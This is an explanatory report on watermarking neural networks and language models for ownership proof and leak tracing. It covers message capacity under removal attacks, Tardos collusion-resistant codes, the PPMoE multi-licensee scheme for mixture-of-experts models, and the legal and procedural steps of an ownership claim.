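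An owner can also add a term to the training loss that makes the message readable with many altered keys. This forces the thief to change the network more but also disturbs the owner's network more. The next table compares the options for protecting copies that are up to 3% worse. Each entry again gives the message length, then the owner's loss in percentage points.

| Scheme | One reading | 100 altered keys | Altered keys and the extra term |
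|---|---|---|---|
| Regularizer method | 3,600; 0.42 | 1,800; 0.25 | 2,000; 0.34 |
| ST-DM | at least 8,192; 0.79 | 7,400; 0.71 | 6,000; 1.04 |
| MTLSign | 1,900; 0.24 | 1,750; 0.23 | 1,700; 0.32 |
| Added pattern | 4,100; 0.36 | 2,500; 0.28 | 2,100; 0.38 |
| Ordinary pictures | 5,000; 0.43 | 4,400; 0.38 | 2,700; 0.47 |
| Near the class boundary | 2,800; 0.25 | 2,050; 0.25 | 1,800; 0.34 |

The extra term is worthwhile only if it shortens the message enough to offset the greater harm done by each bit. In MTLSign, it raised the harm per bit by about half, so the message would have had to shrink by a third to keep the total harm the same. It shrank by only a tenth. With the added pattern, the harm per bit roughly doubled and the message length roughly halved, so the total harm was close to what it would have been without the term. In all four schemes that use secret pictures, including MTLSign,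 the extra term reduced accuracy more than a single reading did at every level of protection. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend altered keys without the extra term.

Some of the reported reductions in accuracy loss are doubtful. For the regularizer method, the paper reports that embedding 1,600 bits lowers accuracy by 0.30 points with one reading and 0.20 with altered keys. The embedding is identical in both cases, so the loss should be too. The results for shorter payloads are better evidence of a benefit.

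The explanation for the benefit also does not hold for keyed sums. Suppose the thief has pushed a sum that should be positive down to −0.05. Random changes to the weights are as likely to lower the sum as to raise it, so on average more than half the readings are still negative, and the vote gives the wrong bit. The same reasoning applies to the stripes in ST-DM. A vote can help when the boundary between right and wrong readings is curved, as it may be for secret pictures, but not when it is straight.

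Yet the regularizer method and ST-DM both improved with altered keys. The changes to the keys were probably biased, perhaps towards the owner's message, because the researchers made them using the owner's marked network and the correct message. If so, the altered keys might also extract that message from networks that never carried it. The paper reports no test of this, so an owner should test the whole procedure on unmarked networks before relying on it.

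### How the result depends on the attacker

Testing one attack gives an upper bound on the capacity. A better attack might reduce it further, so the minimum lengths in the tables could be too short. When Li, Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker 20% or 30% of the training data instead of 10%, the estimated capacity fell in all six schemes. An owner has to estimate how much data a thief is likely to have before using the calculation.

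The test doesn't cover some modifications. Reordering neurons doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it can raise the error rate of a keyed sum to about 50%. The watermark's capacity under the strict definition is then zero even at δ = 0, unless the checker first restores the neurons' order. The calculation also measures the thief's loss only on the original task, but a thief who retrains a stolen CIFAR-10 classifier to recognise traffic signs doesn't care whether it stays accurate on CIFAR-10. In Tondi and colleagues' tests, this kind of retraining left the regularizer and ST-DM messages close to random.

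In another respect the test is harsh, because it assumes that the thief has the key. Li, Zhao and colleagues also work out a case in which the thief doesn't have it and cannot tell the secret pictures from ordinary ones. They assume that the network's accuracy on both kinds of picture falls equally. In a classifier with B classes, a loss of δ then produces a bit error rate of

e = (B / (B − 1)) × δ / 2

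because a wrong label gets about half of its bits wrong. With ten classes and 1,800 embedded bits, a 1,024-bit identity becomes unreadable at an error rate of 8.8%, which would cost the thief about 16 percentage points. (The paper's approximation of the entropy would give 22.) In the experiment, where the attacker had the key, the corresponding loss was only about 0.84 points.

The 16-point figure is probably far too optimistic, because networks lose their trained responses to secret pictures much faster than their accuracy on the main task. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give random labels to 250 rotated pictures from one class. Fine-tuning reduced its success rate at giving these labels from 92.3% to 16.1%, while its ordinary accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 90.9%.

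Hu and colleagues explain the weakness of such marks by the small amount of information in a label. With ten classes, a label can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 10 = 3.32 bits, and a good classifier uses most of this to identify the picture. The room left for an independent watermark is at most

log<sub>2</sub> 10 − I(predicted label; correct label)

This is zero for a perfect classifier and about half a bit per answer for one that is right 94% of the time and spreads its errors evenly. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) applies a similar argument to watermarks meant to carry over to a copy trained on the model's answers.

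The owner can fit a larger watermark by accepting wrong answers on the secret pictures, but the network may then mislabel other pictures too. When Hu and colleagues gave all 250 secret pictures the same wrong label, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 82.5%. One class makes up 10% of the test pictures, so the network had probably learned to mislabel most of that class. Their own method reads the watermark from the probabilities of the most likely classes, which carry more information than a single label. They report that it reduces performance by at most 0.3%.

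Keeping the key secret can still help a great deal. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tests this for LLMPrint, a fingerprint that identifies language models by their responses to secret prompts. Attackers who had the prompts could evade detection completely, but nearly all the models remained detectable when attackers knew only the general method.

### Capacity in language models

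ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model. More weights should leave more room for a message, but recent results vary widely between methods.

*SEAL*, which ties a language model's hidden states to secret bits, can carry 1,024 bits. After fine-tuning, the black-box extractor misread three of them, so the capacity formula gives a limit of about 994 message bits. *SEAL* reads the bits from the scores the model gives to a small set of tokens, so the owner needs a service that reveals those scores.

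The extractor also corrects for changes caused by fine-tuning. It compares the scores of the original and modified models on a separate set of facts, estimates how far the scores have shifted, and adjusts the reading. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the errors in a 64-bit message from ten to one. By the formula, that raises the capacity from about 24 bits to 57 without embedding anything more.

However, longer messages in SEAL have a noticeable effect on the model. Across 15 language tasks, the average difference in performance between marked and unmarked models rose from 2.2 percentage points with 64 bits to 5.8 with 512. SEAL's developers call this difference negligible, but it is much larger than the losses in the ResNet-50 experiment. Chance probably explains some of it, but chance alone should not make the difference grow with message length.

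Functional Subspace Watermarking reaches its limit much sooner, at about 16 bits. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* reports that longer messages worsened Llama-2-7B's perplexity so much that the model was no longer useful, although the extractor still read every bit correctly. Li and Wang (2022), in *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks*, had found the same problem in image classifiers. When they increased the number of secret pictures from 50 to 1,000, the networks still learned the agreed labels, but their ordinary accuracy fell.

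Language models can memorise far more secret questions and answers. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B 24,576 such pairs without a significant loss of performance. They call the pairs fingerprints, but these are a black-box watermark in the sense used here, because the owner trains them into the model. Each answer is one of three plausible but uncommon tokens, so each pair could in principle store log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and all the pairs together about 39,000 bits. The researchers use the pairs as separate tests of ownership, not to encode a message.

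The answers are chosen to be plausible so that the model needs to change less to learn them. Earlier methods paired ordinary questions with random answers, and using more than 256 pairs significantly reduced performance.

Their results also show the conflict between imperceptibility and robustness at a fixed payload. With 1,024 pairs, 97.1% survived fine-tuning, but the model scored only 58.0 on a set of standard benchmarks. When the researchers kept the weights closer to the original and mixed ordinary text into the training, the score rose to 61.1 but only 77% of the pairs survived. With 8,192 pairs, the share that survived fell to just over 60%, but the number that survived rose from about 790 to more than 4,900.

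These language-model results come mainly from tests of ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning, which are much milder than overwriting by someone who has the key. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated ten recent schemes for identifying language models, using attacks designed around the schemes' specific weaknesses, while keeping the models useful. Much less payload may therefore survive a determined attacker than survives fine-tuning.

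## Tracing a leaked copy and proving ownership

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. Within days of the announcement the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to the *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023) from Senator Hawley's office. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be sending takedown requests. If every researcher had received the same file, a watermark in it could have confirmed that the model was Meta's, which was never in doubt, but could not have shown which researcher leaked it.

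Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had not removed a unique identifier code meant for tracing leaks. If the code was stored beside the weights rather than in them, the next person to copy the model could have deleted it.

A watermarked Mistral model leaked in 2024, and the head of the company blamed a customer's employee. His post, as quoted by VentureBeat, did not explain how Mistral had traced the leak. The watermark could have identified the customer only if each customer's copy had a different one. Mistral may not have needed it, because it was working with only "a few selected customers".

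The same problem arises when several organisations train a model together and each receives the whole model in every round. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EmbTracker* that a shared mark then proves only that the model belongs to the group. Their scheme gives each participant's copy a different secret trigger word, but assumes that participants do not collude.

### How customers can blur their marks

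Customers who work together can subtract one copy from another, which cancels the weights they share and shows where the marks differ. They can also average the copies. Suppose a bit's keyed sum is 3 in one copy and −3 in the other. In the average it is 0, so the extractor reads noise. If the sum is 3 in both copies, it stays at 3. The averaged model usually works about as well as the originals because the copies differ so little.

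Random codewords give some protection when two customers average their copies. The two customers' codewords agree on about half their bits. The averaged copy matches each customer on those bits and on about half of the rest, or about 75% in total, but it matches an innocent customer's codeword on only about 50%.

But three colluders can do better if they can freely set the bits where their codewords differ. For each of these bits, they choose the value that only one of them has. All three codewords agree on a quarter of the positions, and on the others each colluder has a one in three chance of matching the forged copy. Each therefore matches it on ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½ of the bits, the same as an innocent customer. A longer message doesn't help if the owner compares the copy with one codeword at a time.

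### How Tardos codes still find a colluder

A code that Gábor Tardos devised for digital media solves this problem by making some bit values rare. It relies on the marking assumption, that colluders can change only the positions where their codewords differ. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) describes an improved version.

For each position, the owner secretly draws a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each customer a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. When a forged copy turns up, the owner scores every customer at every position. A customer with a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) if the forged copy also has a 1 and loses the same amount if it has a 0. A customer with a 0 gains √(p/(1 − p)) if the forged copy also has a 0 and loses that amount if it has a 1. Sharing a rare value with the forged copy therefore raises a customer's score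 the most.

In the following example, customers A and B combined their copies and C is innocent. A and B agree at positions 1, 3 and 4, so they cannot change those bits. Each cell in the last three columns gives the customer's bit and score.

| Position | p | Forged copy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 (+2) | 1 (+2) | 0 (−0.5) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 (−1) | 0 (+1) | 1 (−1) |
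| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 (+0.5) | 1 (+0.5) | 1 (+0.5) |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 (+0.5) | 0 (+0.5) | 0 (+0.5) |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 (+1) | 1 (−1) | 0 (+1) |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 (+0.5) | 0 (−2) | 0 (−2) |
| Total | | | +3.5 | +1 | −1.5 |

A has the highest score, but six positions are far too few to justify an accusation. An innocent customer's score averages zero whatever the colluders do, and its standard deviation after L positions is √L. For six positions that is about 2.4, so an innocent customer could easily score 3.5 by chance.

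Longer codewords separate the two groups. With c colluders, each gains about 2/(πc) per position on average, so a typical colluder's score grows in proportion to L while the noise grows only with √L. For n customers and a chance ε of accusing anyone innocent, the colluders' average score reaches a safe threshold at about

L = (π²/2) c² ln(n/ε)

The length grows with the square of the coalition's size because each extra colluder weakens the evidence against the others. Laarhoven and de Weger prove that this length, with its constant of π²/2 ≈ 4.93, is enough for very large coalitions, and that a constant of 23.79 is enough for coalitions of any size. Tardos's original constant was 100.

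With 10,000 customers and a one in a million chance of a false accusation, the formula with the constant 23.79 gives a code length of about 2,200 bits for two colluders and 13,700 for five. Against a single leaker, 177 bits were enough. The longest message that Tondi and colleagues embedded in ResNet-18 had 16,384 bits, so a code for five colluders would barely fit. According to *The Blob* (2020), if damage to the mark makes a share e of the positions where the colluders agree unreadable, the code must be 1/(1 − e)² times as long. If 20% of those positions are unreadable, the code must be 56% longer.

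*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) applies these codes to a small classifier of handwritten digits. Each secret picture is a position in the code, and the label the model gives it is the symbol at that position. The owner queries the suspect model one picture at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, since every query reveals a secret picture to the thief. The marking assumption sometimes fails here, because a network made by averaging the colluders' copies may give a label that none of those copies gave. The paper reports that the method still identified colluders.

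The same copies carry a second mark in the weights, which the owner can read after obtaining the file. Each customer is assigned a direction at right angles to everyone else's, and training turns a keyed projection of the weights towards it. When c customers average their copies equally, each colluder's score should fall from 1 to 1/√c, or about 0.45 for five colluders, while innocent customers' scores should stay near zero. However, the owner has to train a network for every customer, and 1,000 directions serve only 1,000 customers.

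### PPMoE: one set of adapters for every licensee

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, released in November 2026, avoids separate training runs. Its scheme, PPMoE, watermarks models in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The watermark determines which expert the router chooses when the owner sends a secret prompt.

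Each licensee's codeword has 16 symbols, and each symbol has four possible values. Every position has its own secret trigger, a string of rare words or punctuation at the start of a prompt. Every value at that position has its own expert. For example, the third trigger might activate expert 17 in a copy whose third symbol is 0, and expert 41 in a copy whose third symbol is 2. The owner prepares the copies in four steps:

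1. Choose three or four middle layers, set aside the experts that ordinary text uses most, and assign one of the others to each of the 64 combinations of position and value.
2. Train a LoRA adapter for each combination while the model itself stays frozen. The loss rewards the adapter for making the router choose the assigned expert when the right trigger is present. It penalises effects on ordinary text and on the other triggers.
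3. At every second training step, switch on a random adapter for each of the other 15 positions too, so that the adapters learn to work together.
4. For each new licensee, draw a codeword in the Tardos style and add the 16 matching adapters to the model's attention weights.

The marked attention weights are

W<sub>u</sub> = W + (α/r) Σ<sub>i</sub> B<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub>

where B<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub> is the change that the adapter for the i-th symbol has learned and α/r is a fixed scale. The attention layers prepare the hidden states that the router receives, so the router and the experts can stay as they were. Training all the adapters took 1.3 hours for OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, on one graphics processor. Each new copy then took 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer.

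Without step 3, the owner could recover the full codeword from only 25 of 50 copies, because the 16 adapters interfered with one another.

If the owner has the leaked file, they can read the codeword by running the triggers and seeing which experts respond. They can also subtract the original weights and calculate which mixture of the 64 adapters best explains the difference. Adapters in the copy get a coefficient near 1, and the others get nearly 0. This second method requires the owner to keep the unmarked model secret. If the owner doesn't have the file, they compare the suspect model's answers with those that differently marked copies would be likely to give.

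The PPMoE paper tested 50 copies of each of five models. Both white-box methods read every symbol correctly, and with 10,000 licensees they still identified every copy. Black-box reading from text alone took 128 queries per copy and recovered 234 of 240 full codewords, or 97.5%. The paper's headline figure of at least 98.8% counts individual symbols, but a single wrong symbol can point to the wrong licensee. With access to token probabilities and 256 queries, black-box reading recovered 239 codewords.

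### What PPMoE costs the model

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of each model before and after marking, averaged over three marked copies.

| Model | School mathematics | Programming | Factual questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 67.6 → 65.0 | 25.8 → 27.4 | 18.4 → 17.6 | 52.6 → 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 39.3 → 38.9 | 29.4 → 27.7 | 19.2 → 19.8 | 45.7 → 38.3 |
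| Moonlight | 67.4 → 62.7 | 55.8 → 49.9 | 19.3 → 20.0 | 42.4 → 38.2 |
| Qwen3 | 86.6 → 85.1 | 76.2 → 73.7 | 27.6 → 27.3 | 63.8 → 67.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 92.7 → 90.6 | 77.4 → 74.1 | 24.3 → 23.8 | 77.1 → 78.2 |

The average loss is 1.6 percentage points. All five models got worse at mathematics and four got worse at programming, where Moonlight lost almost six points, so the developers seem too generous in calling the loss of utility negligible. Perplexity changed by 2.3% on average, but part of that test used text from the same collection as the adapters' training data, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

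### Removing the mark, or averaging it away

Deleting the experts that ordinary text uses least was the most effective removal attack, since the mark's experts are among them. Deleting a quarter of the experts in each marked layer changed perplexity by at most 2.1% but left only 69% to 77% of the symbols readable from the router's choices. The calculation from the weights still recovered every codeword, because the adapters are in the attention layers, not the experts. This calculation also worked in nearly every case after the attention weights were quantized to 3 bits.

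After fine-tuning, at least 98% of the symbols were readable from the router's choices. But this fine-tuning attack lasted only 300 steps with two examples per step, much less than many people use to adapt a model.

To test collusion, the developers averaged the weights of 2 to 100 copies. Each cell gives the largest coalition in which they always identified every member, then the largest in which they always identified at least one.

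| Codeword | Adapters | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 symbols, 4 values | 32 | 5; 8 | 2; 3 | 0; 0 |
| 16 symbols, 4 values (default) | 64 | 20; 30 | 8; 8 | 5; 5 |
| 32 symbols, 4 values | 128 | 64; 100 | 16; 20 | 8; 8 |
| 8 symbols, 16 values | 128 | 64; 100 | 20; 20 | 8; 8 |
| 12 symbols, 16 values | 192 | 64; 100 | 50; 64 | 20; 20 |

The paper's claim that PPMoE can trace coalitions of up to 100 members comes from a test with 100 licensees, all of them guilty, so any accusation would have been correct. A more informative result is that PPMoE could trace coalitions of up to five among 10,000 licensees with the default code.

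Even five is surprising, because the default codeword holds only 32 bits and a Tardos code would need thousands. PPMoE manages with so few because averaging leaves exact fractions in the weights. If five licensees average their copies and the coefficients at one position are 0.6 and 0.4, three of them had the first value and two had the second. The owner then looks for a group of licensees whose codewords fit the fractions at all 16 positions. This can work only if there are at least as many possible sets of fractions as coalitions:

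C(n, c) ≤ C(c + q − 1, q − 1)<sup>k</sup>

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, q is the number of values and k is the number of symbols. For the default code and 10,000 licensees, the condition holds for up to 14 colluders. In the tests, tracing failed for some coalitions of eight, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

PPMoE therefore uses Tardos's random codebook but lacks his guarantee, which covers any strategy that respects the marking assumption. The developers tested it only against averaging. Colluders might average their copies in unequal shares, take different layers from different copies, or fine-tune the average, and each would change the fractions. They could also subtract one copy from another to find the adapters that differ, then try to remove those adapters.

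### The steps of an ownership claim

An owner who finds a suspect copy has to convince somebody else. The published protocols differ in detail, but a sound claim based on weights would have five steps:

1. Before releasing the model, commit to the key and the message.
2. Obtain the suspect weights.
3. Have a third party run the extractor.
4. State the probability of a false match.
5. Answer any rival claim.

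*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) sets out the first step for a black-box mark, and the same procedure works for a mark in the weights. The owner calculates

c = H(message, key, random number)

with a hash function H and sends c to a timestamping service. The hash reveals nothing about the key, so publishing it doesn't help anyone remove the mark. In a dispute, the owner discloses the three inputs and the verifier recalculates c. A claimant who made up a key later, for example by reversing rows to fit the weights, cannot produce a matching hash with an early date. The owner should commit to the extractor and the acceptance threshold as well. With a mark for each customer, the commitment should include the list of who received which codeword, or the owner could decide afterwards whose codeword it was.

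The second step, getting the weights, is easy if the thief has published the file. Otherwise, PPMoE's developers expect owners to rely on court-ordered disclosure. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González suggest gathering black-box evidence first to justify the request for the weights. This is a good reason to embed both kinds of mark.

The verifier learns the key in the third step and could use it to erase the mark, so the disclosure should be confidential. The verifier should also run the whole procedure, including any realignment of neurons, on several unrelated models to check for false matches.

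The probability in the fourth step must account for every model and customer the owner checked and every key the owner registered. Commitments take little effort to create, so a dishonest claimant could register millions of keys and disclose only the one that happens to match. A timestamp alone does not prevent this, but a registry that accepts only one key per model would.

A thief may have added a second mark to the stolen model. If both sides have valid commitments, the earlier commitment should win, because the thief could not have marked the model before obtaining it. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* suggests also asking both sides for the unmarked original and a copy with a single mark, which only the true owner should have.

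### False claims with valid timestamps

A dishonest claimant may not need to see the victim's model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this attack on black-box marks and fingerprints, where a judge checks how a suspect model labels a set of secret pictures. The claimant slightly alters ordinary pictures so that the claimant's own classifier mislabels them, then registers them with a timestamp. Because such pictures often fool other classifiers too, an independent classifier released later can make the same mistakes and appear to be stolen.

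Liu and colleagues tested six schemes with 100 pictures each. At the threshold they consider most sensible, the false claims succeeded against every scheme and every suspect model, including Amazon's Rekognition face-analysis service. One scheme resisted some of the claims, but only at the strictest threshold. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the claimant's own models. The claimant's classifier could also be much less accurate than the victim's. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with 75% accuracy was enough to claim ownership of one with 86%.

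To guard against false claims, the judge could choose the pictures, or try them on independently trained models and reject the claim if those also appear stolen. A developer can also train a classifier to resist altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of pictures supporting a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same kind of false claim made with fingerprints. According to *iSeal* (2025), anyone with a model's weights can claim the model just by calculating a purely passive fingerprint.

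The study by Liu and colleagues does not cover marks that an extractor reads from the weights. Such marks should be much safer from this attack. The attack works because independently trained classifiers make similar mistakes, but their weights are very different, so a key fixed in advance should match them only by chance.

A timestamp older than the disputed copy does not prove ownership when models share an ancestor. A dishonest claimant could take a popular public model, make up a key that fits its weights, and register the key. The key would probably match models that others later fine-tune from the same base, and its timestamp would be older than all of them. The verifier should therefore also run the extractor on the public base model. If the mark is there, the timestamp must be older than the base model too.

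### What a match proves

If a claim passes all these checks, the match is strong evidence that the suspect weights descend from the marked ones. It is weaker evidence of who is to blame. A licensee's codeword identifies whose copy leaked, but an employee may have leaked it or an intruder may have stolen it. The licensee could also argue that the owner leaked the weights, since the owner can make an identical copy.

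Failing to find a match doesn't prove the suspect innocent, since the thief may have erased the mark or trained a new model on the original's answers. PPMoE assumes that a thief cannot afford large-scale distillation. That is reasonable if the thief is a small company, but less so for the AI firms in the US agencies' September 2026 warning.

A match also doesn't prove that the owner has a legal right in the weights. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), no single intellectual property right covers a whole AI system in the United States. Copyright protects its code, patents protect eligible methods, and trade secret law protects weights, datasets and prompts.

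Trade secret protection suits a model that the owner keeps private or gives to a few customers under confidentiality agreements, but it is little use for weights the owner has published. After a leak, the owner would have to show that the model was secret and that the other side obtained or used it improperly. A watermark can help with the second point by linking the other side's file to a confidential copy.

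It is doubtful that copyright protects model weights. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret* explains that US copyright does not cover functional aspects such as a model's architecture or training methods, and that only humans can be authors. A training program sets the weights automatically, so an owner may struggle to show human authorship. Registration can also conflict with secrecy, because the copy deposited with the Copyright Office becomes at least partly public. Vice reports that Meta nevertheless described the LLaMA leak as "copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use" in a takedown notice.

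Other people may also have rights in the weights. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that, in the Copyright Office's view, weights may contain copies of works in the training data. If so, even a model's undisputed owner could infringe copyright in those works by distributing the model without permission.

A licence avoids some of these questions because the customer has agreed to its terms. If the contract forbids passing the model on, a mark that identifies the customer's copy is direct evidence of where the breach began, although the owner may still have to show that the customer was responsible. The contract doesn't bind a stranger who downloads the leaked file, so the owner has to rely on trade secret law or copyright against that person.
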